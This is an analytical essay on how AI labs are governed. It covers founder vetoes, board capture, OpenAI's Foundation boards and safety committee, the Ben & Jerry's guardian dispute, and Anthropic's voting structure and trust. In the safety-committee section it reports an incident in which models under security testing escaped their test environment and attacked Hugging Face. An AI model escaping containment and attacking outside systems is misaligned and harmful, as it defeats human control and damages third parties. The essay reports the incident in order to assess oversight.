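*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested the theory on 609 mutual funds, which made more than 150,000 decisions to buy shares. Funds whose managers had to agree made fewer bad purchases, but missed more good ones, than funds where any one manager could buy alone. Funds with a single manager fell in between, as the theory predicts, but the difference between them and the funds that required agreement was not statistically significant. That comparison is the closest to adding a veto to a founder's decisions, so the evidence for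 a veto is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers breast cancer screening, where mistakes can be fatal. The first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers, and second readers who could not see the first readers' verdicts found another 82. Adding the second readers raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 mammograms and false alarms from 24.4 to 28.7 per 1,000.

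Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women in England to study whether seeing the first reader's decision affects the second reader's. When the first reader had called a woman back for more tests, second readers disagreed 33.0 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 38.6 percent if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing wrong, seeing the decision made almost no difference. This weakens the comparison with founders, because a founder who approves a release resembles a reader who has found nothing wrong. However, Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83 percent of cancers when second readers could not see the first decision and 76 percent when they could.

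The English screening centers differed in other ways that may explain part of the result. Also, probably few of the second readers owed their jobs to the first, as Tarn's research director does to Holt. He can partly protect his independence by reading the original test results and writing down his verdict before he hears hers.

### The unilateralist's curse

If everyone with a say has a veto, nothing happens until they all agree, but if any one of them can act alone, each additional person makes a mistaken action more likely. Suppose that five people each have the password needed to publish a model's weights and that publication would do harm. Each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that someone publishes is 41 percent. For N people who each misjudge the step with probability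 p, the chance that someone publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The problem can arise even when no one is selfish or biased. In effect, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and a larger group is likely to contain someone more optimistic.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five people each independently object to 5 percent of safe releases, about 23 percent of safe releases will be blocked.

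An organization should therefore let nobody publish weights or relax a safety rule alone, but it can let several people each block such a decision, because it can reconsider a mistaken block the following week. It still needs a way to settle objections, or it will lose nearly a quarter of its safe releases.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest majority voting as one remedy. If five people, including the founder, vote independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if two of them always vote with the founder, those three form a majority, and the error rate returns to 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues advise people who disagree with the group to "comply in action, defy in thought", which lets the group act together while its members keep their independent opinions.

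*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that the curse does less harm than this suggests, because people who defied their peers have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved. Petrov's case fits the rule well, since he prevented a dangerous step, but Ellsberg's does not. His case is a reason to limit releases by people acting alone, but not reports of wrongdoing.

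*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the formula assumes people just follow their own judgment. A more reflective person would notice that acting alone matters only if everyone else has decided not to act, which suggests that the others have seen a problem. In the post's example, 15 people each have a first impression that is right 75 percent of the time, and those who think the step is good take it only about 15 percent of the time. Even among people who reason this way, mistakes fall much faster as the group grows if it takes a majority vote than if each person decides alone.

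### Founders who depart from the industry's course

Founders' results vary more than other leaders' do. Defenders of founder control can argue that this variation is bad only if the usual course is good. If the whole industry is heading for disaster, a committee will probably go along with it, while a founder with full control might stop.

The premise is plausible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

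A founder free to depart from the industry's course may choose a safer one, but a reckless founder can do more harm than a cautious one can do good. Suppose the five people with passwords are instead five labs, each able to take the harmful step. If one lab's founder never takes it, the chance that at least one lab does falls from 41 to 34 percent, whereas a founder who always takes it raises the chance to 100 percent. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) sees a similar danger in countries that concentrate authority. They may get a very good ruler or a very bad one, and a bad one can quickly do enough damage to hold the country back for a long time.

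Sincerely believing that AI might kill everyone may not make a founder cautious either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe caused by either rival would hit both, so waiting protects neither of them. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect when they deploy, and both may deploy even when they expect to lose by doing so.

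Tan's result depends on the assumption that coming second is worth almost nothing. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race has begun, in which rivals can agree to hold back if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first.

A founder who can halt work alone, but not release a model alone, can still provide much, but not all, of the benefit of caution. Colleagues with a veto may prefer to do what other labs do when the founder wants to turn down a large investor or publish a warning about the whole industry.

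The list of ten decisions gives some evidence of whether a founder tends to be more or less cautious than her colleagues. Holt overruled her colleagues twice, once to soften a report and once to release a tool that could help attackers. The one time a colleague changed Holt's mind, she moved toward caution. Three cases cannot prove much, but they give the funder no reason to think that Holt's freedom to overrule her colleagues makes Tarn safer.

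## Choosing directors who can disagree with the founder

The outside directors of Tarn Research have the votes to dismiss Karin Holt, but they let through all three proposals they could have blocked. A board can end up like this without anyone intending it, and adding one skeptical director may not be enough to change it.

### How capture happens

A board's deference to its founder usually begins with recruitment. A new organization has no reputation of its own, so the founder asks people who already trust her, such as a former colleague or an early donor, to join the board. They may be excellent directors, but they joined because of her, and she had no reason to look for people who would say no to her.

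The founder writes the agenda and the summaries that directors read, and decides which staff come to the meeting. A director who suspects a problem has only her account to rely on, and most people dislike raising an objection they can't support.

Over the years, directors and the founder become friends, invest in the same companies or recommend each other for other boards. In a field as small as AI safety, a director's next grant or job may also depend on the founder's good opinion, so voting against the founder could put it at risk.

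The founder also outlasts the outside directors. If a board has eight of them and one leaves each year, nobody but the founder will remember a decision from nine years ago. When the founder wants to relax a safety rule, new directors have to ask the founder why the organization adopted it.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested part of this account in *Co-opted Boards*, which measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to results, and their companies invested more. The share of independent directors who had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how closely a board monitored than the usual count of independent directors.

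This seems to conflict with Adams and colleagues' finding that the chief executive's part in choosing directors made no measurable difference. But they looked at how much share prices moved, whereas Coles and colleagues looked at dismissals and pay, which a board decides directly. Neither study covers safety. The measure is of little use for founders, because almost every director of a founder-led organization joined after the founder did. An organization can learn more by asking who first suggested each director and who decides whether that director gets another term.

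### Why a friendly board may hear more

Adams and Ferreira, two of the researchers who linked powerful chief executives to extreme results, use a model in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) to argue that shareholders can do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but also gives it more grounds to interfere, so the tougher the board, the less the chief executive will want to tell it.

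Suppose ten safety problems arise in a year. A friendly board hears about eight and acts on half, so it deals with four. A tough board acts on every problem it hears about, but the founder tells it about only three, so it deals with three. If it can learn about seven without relying on the founder, it deals with seven.

The theory depends on the chief executive deciding what the board finds out. That is a fair description of Tarn, but a large lab also has staff, auditors and sometimes embedded evaluators who could report to directors. Independent directors may make things worse if the founder is their only source of information, so an organization should arrange a second source before it appoints them or at the same time.

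### Who appoints the directors

| Who appoints | What this protects against | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founder | Directors who don't understand the work or want to change its purpose | Directors feel they owe the founder their seats |
| The existing board | A takeover by investors or one large donor | A captured board chooses more directors like itself |
| Investors | A founder who is incompetent or enriches themselves | Investors lose money when the company delays a release |
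| A separate trust | Pressure to put profit first | Trustees may know little about the company and answer to nobody |
| Staff | A board that hears only the founder's account | Staff may be loyal to the founder or own shares |
| An outside body, such as a university | Directors who all come from the founder's circle | The body may lose interest or choose famous people with no time |

One reason to let staff elect directors is that researchers see the evidence on safety first. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of its 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Directors elected by those employees would probably have taken his side. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites an argument that employees paid in shares will care more about profit than about a social mission. A small nonprofit has no shares, so election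 by staff may work better there.

The methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them, with no single appointer filling a majority of seats. However, directors may vote the way their appointer wants. When the board of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's decided in 2022 to sue its owner, Unilever, the two directors Unilever had appointed voted against the suit.

The power to renew or remove a director can matter more than the power to appoint one. A director nominated by a university is not very independent if the founder decides each year whether to keep her.

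### Terms, the chair, expertise and money

Term limits remove directors who have grown too close to the founder, but they also remove those who have learned enough to argue. If directors may serve for six years and the founder stays for eighteen, the founder will work with three different boards and know more than each of them. Term limits are therefore most useful when someone other than the founder chooses the replacements. Staggered terms also help, because they prevent the founder from replacing most of the board in one year.

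A chair who is not the founder can decide what the board discusses, ask for the original test results and hold part of every meeting without the founder, but only if the chair has time to do so. Letting the founder's office draft the agenda returns most of this control to the founder.

At least two directors should understand AI safety well enough to question a test result. If only one does, the others will tend to defer to that director, and the founder has to persuade only one person. Experts come from a small field, and many have worked for the labs or with the founders. One of the two can be a former lab employee, who will know where problems are likely to be, but the other should come from elsewhere.

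A director can depend financially on the founder through more than shares and fees. Each director could list once a year the income, investments or grants they might lose if the founder turned against them. At a charity, the list should include money that the director's employer receives from the founder's main donors.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI is the most important current test of these ideas. The board of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses its own new members and appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, almost all the Foundation's directors also took seats on the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives "to avoid fragmented governance" as one reason for this overlap.

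In July 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, both boards gained David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its own board only. After Christiano's appointment, the membership was:

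| Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- |
| Both boards | Sam Altman (chief executive), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Bret Taylor (chair of both), David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Foundation only, with a non-voting observer's place at the company | Zico Kolter (chair of the safety committee), Paul Christiano |

Of the ten directors other than Altman, only D'Angelo was on the board that dismissed him in 2023. Coles and colleagues' method classes directors as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office. Counting from Altman's return, the board is 90 percent co-opted. This probably overstates his influence, because the method ignores who chose the directors, and a founder who wanted a compliant board would be unlikely to choose Christiano.

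The overlap between the boards is a more serious weakness. If the nine shared directors make a bad decision at the company, the Foundation's board decides whether to remove them, and they hold most of its votes. Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of the nine to reach a majority of six. Taylor's position has the same problem. He is not the chief executive, but he chairs both the Foundation's board and the company board it oversees.

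### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit as little more than a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. The two lists, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), largely match. The main conditions on directors are:

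- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive.
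- A majority of the company's directors must be independent.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must have no seat on the company's board.

The second condition goes well beyond the balancing that ordinary PBC law requires. It also addresses part of Weiss's concern about conflicts, at least as written.

The conditions on independence are weaker. The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Directors who sit on both boards must have yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. When CalMatters published *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI had not answered questions about what would keep the Foundation independent.

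Christiano was appointed to the Foundation's board about seven weeks before the deadline for a second director without a company seat. His appointment satisfies Delaware's wording, which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's wording requires "at least one current" director besides the chair, which could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 should have given up a company seat. The difference is small in practice, because nine of eleven Foundation directors sat on both boards after his appointment, and eight of ten would have if an existing director had given up a company seat instead.

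Stockholders can also remove some of the company's directors. A two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months, or three on a board of nine, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change. But the Foundation held 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed. If it opposed a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote in favor, and a vote against by Microsoft, which held roughly 27 percent, would be enough to block it. The Foundation would also choose the replacements.

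### The Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, Carrier Management (2024) reported that Altman would be one of the directors leading the committee, which meant he would help oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September. Its chair, Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) said he worked mainly on AI safety and robustness.

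At the time of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony in a May 2026 trial, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), is some evidence that it has. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

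Two formal delays are better than none, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how long they lasted or what worried the committee. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

The committee's clearest power, to halt releases, also comes late in a model's development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Halting a release could not have prevented this, because the models attacked during testing. The committee can also require other precautions, but it first has to hear about the problem. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that they did not need to stop it. It is not public whether anyone told the committee.

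Kolter is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, but the company's management may not have told those directors either. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. A chair who sees the nonprofit that way is unlikely to ask for more oversight staff.

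Money is another concern. Vélez and Vince both run businesses that OpenAI features on its website as customers. A customer may want the next model soon, even if it does not depend on OpenAI as a supplier might. The Foundation has a much larger interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee toward speed. Even a director with no personal investments is responsible for a charity whose wealth depends on the company.

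Christiano gives the committee a second expert who has publicly said that the danger is acute, which was its most obvious need. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged outsiders to judge developers by behavior they can verify.

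Because Christiano has said this publicly, he would find it harder to approve a weak safety case without explaining himself. But he has one of eleven votes at the Foundation and none at the company. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will have to stay out of all model evaluations and anything else that concerns OpenAI. The government will therefore lose some of the expertise that OpenAI gains.

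The attorneys general set rules for the committee's chair but none for its other members. The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the conditions do not require notice when it replaces inconvenient members. A regulator could close this gap by asking for notice, with reasons, whenever a member leaves the committee.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

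Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little, because founders and investors wear them down. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. Investors cannot replace guardians, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity, so little stops guardians from pursuing their own idea of the mission badly. The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses.

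To buy Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever accepted an eleven-member board with nine independent directors, who would choose their own successors and could be removed only by one another. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides mostly settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

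In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board decided to announce an end to sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Ben & Jerry's told its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence saying the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned it. Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger apparently could not stop selling in the territories while still selling in Israel.

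At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Zinger, the licensee whose sales in the territories the directors had wanted to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by making him the owner of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

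The board sued Unilever the next month. Under a settlement that December, later amended, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or their growers. The two sides then disagreed about which groups should get the money, and in November 2024 the board sued again.

After Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only Magnum's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. Whatever the court decides, the episode shows that people who can set directors' term limits can use them to remove their critics.

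Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the 2023 dismissal at OpenAI the same way, because it nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers later left. They think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce the risk of a repeat. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but accept that this makes its trustees more likely to do too little.

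### How far the lesson carries over

The damage to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter say its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but they note that it published disappointing results in the same period. One of the reports they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's resignation, but the headline of the Reuters story they cite links it to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. It is clearer that the board failed to achieve its own aim, though it did obtain money for Palestinian farmers.

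Harm to investors is also a poor test of guardians, because their job is sometimes to give up investors' profits. Fried and Reiter accept this and count an arrangement as a clear failure only if it harms the mission as well as investors. They write that they don't know whether protecting OpenAI's guardians from investors makes society better off.

The best reply to them is that Ben & Jerry's had the wrong kind of guardian board. Its directors could take a position on almost any social question, but Unilever chose the chief executive, who ran the website and managed the staff. Unilever could also sell the disputed business without the directors. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may not have understood the limits of their own power. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from such companies and argues that the parent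 should owe them duties that protect their mission.

OpenAI's committee oversees a narrower subject and, on paper, has more complete power over it. It can hold back one model for a month without dismissing anyone or ending a business relationship. Doing too little is the worse error because the company can release a delayed model later but cannot undo permanent harm. The public record since the restructuring also gives more reason to worry that the committee knows too little than that it interferes too much.

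Fried and Reiter's stronger objection to relying on guardians at one or two labs is that competitors without guardians will take whatever business the cautious labs refuse. As with the careless rival in the earlier arithmetic on vetoes, this weakens the case for guardians where the possible harm is moderate, but not where it is catastrophic.

Ben & Jerry's does offer a warning about defining a board's authority. Its founding documents called the social mission "nonpartisan" and required any new aims to fit its history, yet the board and the parent company still ended up in court over what the board could do. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that determines when its directors must ignore profit and what its committee can block. Agreeing on that definition will be easier before a disputed release than during one.

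## Dividing voting power so that no founder decides alone

A founder with enough votes can replace directors who disagree. A company can reduce this problem by requiring several people to agree on how to cast its controlling votes. Anthropic is the main example among AI labs. Its seven co-founders share one controlling vote, a trust elects most of the board, and employees vote on a few matters.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

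| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (a single share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
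| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote settles most questions that come before shareholders. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*, based on the final prospectus, that it also elects three of the seven directors, so the founders have enough votes to fill those seats without anyone else's support. Lichtenberg notes that selling more stock does not dilute Class F.

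The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had these extra votes before, and that the aim was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Before the listing, according to loops, investors with preferred shares elected one director and ordinary shareholders elected two. The founders' share now decides all three seats, so investors lost the seat they had, while the trust still has four.

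Members of the public who bought shares have almost no say. They bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate of the company's value, about $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold roughly 35 percent of these as Class N. On those figures, the buyers in the offering hold about a tenth of Class A, or 5 percent of the general vote. The founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each before the offering, give them another 7 percent.

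### How seven people use one share

Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of its seven members can direct the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Even if the Amodeis vote together, they need two of the other five members for a majority.

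If the rule remains a simple majority, the number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave: four of six, three of five, three of four, and two of three. Once only three founders remain, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote.

A smaller group also makes more mistakes. If each founder independently misjudges one question in ten, a majority vote will be wrong about 0.3 percent of the time with seven founders and 2.8 percent with three. Deference to the chief executive can raise the error rate about as much as losing four founders. If all seven follow the chief executive on a quarter of questions and judge the rest independently, the majority will be wrong about 2.7 percent of the time.

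If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, a new director who gets 60 percent of the Class A votes also gets 60 percent of the Class F votes, and wins. Six members can deadlock by splitting three against three, but seven can deadlock only if someone abstains or they divide among three or more options.

This rule prevents deadlock, but it gives the decision to the shareholders Class F exists to keep out. If the founders split over whether to keep a director who had delayed a profitable model, investors would decide. A founder who expected investors' support would also have less reason to compromise with the other founders.

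### What the trust controls

The trustees can act only through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq rules allow because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from needing a fully independent committee. Amodei, a founder, will therefore learn about each new trustee before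 the appointment. She can't veto it, but she has time to object in private, and the trustees may listen to her because they expect to work with her for years.

The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt should shrink as the trust replaces the trustees the founders helped choose.

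So far the trust has had trouble keeping its majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned the next month, and his seat was still vacant in October. The trustees could avoid such gaps by keeping a list of candidates ready.

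Staff can also affect the trust's majority. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats requires extra approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee stock to break ties on some corporate issues, apparently including disputes over a director the trust has chosen. If founders and staff together can keep the trust's candidate out of that seat, the trust is sure of only three seats. The founders' share controls another three, so whichever side fills the remaining seat has a majority of the seven.

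Staff won't necessarily side with the founders. The co-founders get no Class E shares, so they cannot outvote employees in the employees' own ballot. But most staff joined a company the founders already ran, and their Class A shares may lose value if the trust wins a dispute with the chief executive.

### Who could end the trust

Before the listing, stockholders could reportedly end Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust with 85 percent of the votes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune still described the power to end the trust as a kill switch.

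The rule is not in the version of the charter that loops examined in October. That version allowed the trust's special shares to become ordinary ones only if the trust and the holders of large majorities of several classes of stock consented. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

It is unclear whether the 85 percent rule survived the listing, or whether Class F votes would count toward it. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from a variety of parties, which sounds more complicated than a single threshold. But the answer matters a great deal, as the arithmetic shows. If the rule did survive and Class F counts, the outcome depends mainly on the founders:

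| What the founders do with Class F | Class A votes needed to end the trust |
| --- | --- |
| Vote to end it | About 70% |
| Fail to agree, so that Class F follows Class A | 85% |
| Vote to keep it | Impossible |

The first figure comes from subtracting the founders' 50.1 percent from the required 85 percent. The remaining 34.9 percentage points must come from Class A, which holds 49.9 percent. If the founders also vote their own Class A shares to end the trust, they need about 65 percent of everyone else's.

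If Class F does not count, 15 percent of Class A is enough to block the trust's removal. The founders own about 14 percent, so for now they are just short of being able to block it alone. Once they have given away 80 percent of their equity, as they have pledged, their stake would fall to about 3 percent. However, giving away shares may not always mean giving up the votes. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

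Under either version, the trust is much safer with the founders' support than without it. That is reassuring if the main threat comes from investors, but less so if the trustees are considering opposing the founders, because they would know that the founders could help abolish the trust.

### If the chief executive is wrong and the other founders object

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to relax a safety rule so that a model can be released sooner, and the other six founders think this is a mistake. They can direct the Class F vote without him, so he cannot use the founders' votes to protect himself.

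They still have no direct way to stop the release, because shareholders do not vote on releases. They could replace him and any allies in the three board seats that the general vote fills, but probably not before the release, and those three directors could not dismiss him as chief executive without the vote of at least one director the trust elected. It would be quicker to go to the trust's directors first, because if all four of their seats are filled, they can dismiss him without the other three.

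This may still be too slow if the board learns of the release only afterwards. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on such decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority holds when the company misses a revenue target. Requiring the board's consent before a high-risk release would help the objecting founders more than their voting majority does.

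Even so, they are in a much stronger position than six senior colleagues at a company where the chief executive controls the votes. Amodei would know that he could lose his seat on the board, and the trust's directors would hear from six informed people that he was wrong.

### If all seven founders make the same mistake

If all seven wrongly believe that a new safety test is reliable, they will vote together, and sharing control among them will provide no protection. Class A shareholders cannot outvote them and might not want to, since a delay would cost them money.

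Only the trust's directors then have both the votes to stop the release and some independence from the founders. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. As a drug company's chief executive, Narasimhan is used to asking whether ambiguous trial results justify selling a product. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they would need someone inside the lab, or an outside evaluator, to tell them that the test was flawed.

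If the trust's directors did order a delay, the founders could fight over the seat that needs extra approval, and staff would have the deciding vote. Many employees would have learned to trust the same test from the same people. The founders could also threaten to leave. The structure is weakest in this case, because the directors would be in the position of Weiss's guardian, who gives in to someone the company cannot do without.

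### If most of the founders leave

Class F keeps its full 50.1 percent while three founders remain in Founder LLC. Once there have been fewer than three for 90 days, Class F disappears and Class A holds the entire general vote. Vonk notes that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

The trust would still elect its four directors, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Ordinary shareholders would elect the other three. Directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the board's seats up for election each year. A hostile investor would therefore need up to three years to win all three shareholder seats, and would still have only a minority.

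The greater danger may be to the trust itself. If the 85 percent rule still applies, the founders' 50.1 percent would no longer prevent investors from ending the trust. It would depend on the holders of 15 percent of Class A refusing to vote against it. The trust would probably survive for a few years, since people who dislike it may sell their shares instead of organizing against it. But a long fall in the share price could unite investors against the trust, and the people who best understood why it existed would be gone.

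Someone with no commitment to the mission could also obtain the trust's own Class T share. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. But Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against profit, so these provisions protect the mission much less than a trustee who believes in it would.

### A shield for safety, or a way around the trust

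On a favorable reading, Class F lets the founders put safety ahead of shareholders. In a letter published with the prospectus, they reserve the option to move more slowly than they could, even if that puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Vonk reports that they give the example of a model they initially held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. An ordinary listed company that did this repeatedly might face a campaign to replace its directors. At Anthropic, such a campaign would fail unless the founders supported it or fell out with each other.

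This protection applies to votes but not to funding. Rijo found in the October exhibits that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose funding as well as sales during a long pause. The listing makes this less urgent. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, and it cannot pay for them without selling a lot of AI.

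Mowshowitz's reading is less favorable. In October 2026 he concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, and that together with employees they could overrule the trust. He also thought the filing played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety, and he inferred from it that Anthropic would not slow down the most advanced AI development unless the whole industry did. The founders' letter does not really contradict him, because a company can keep the option to slow down without ever using it.

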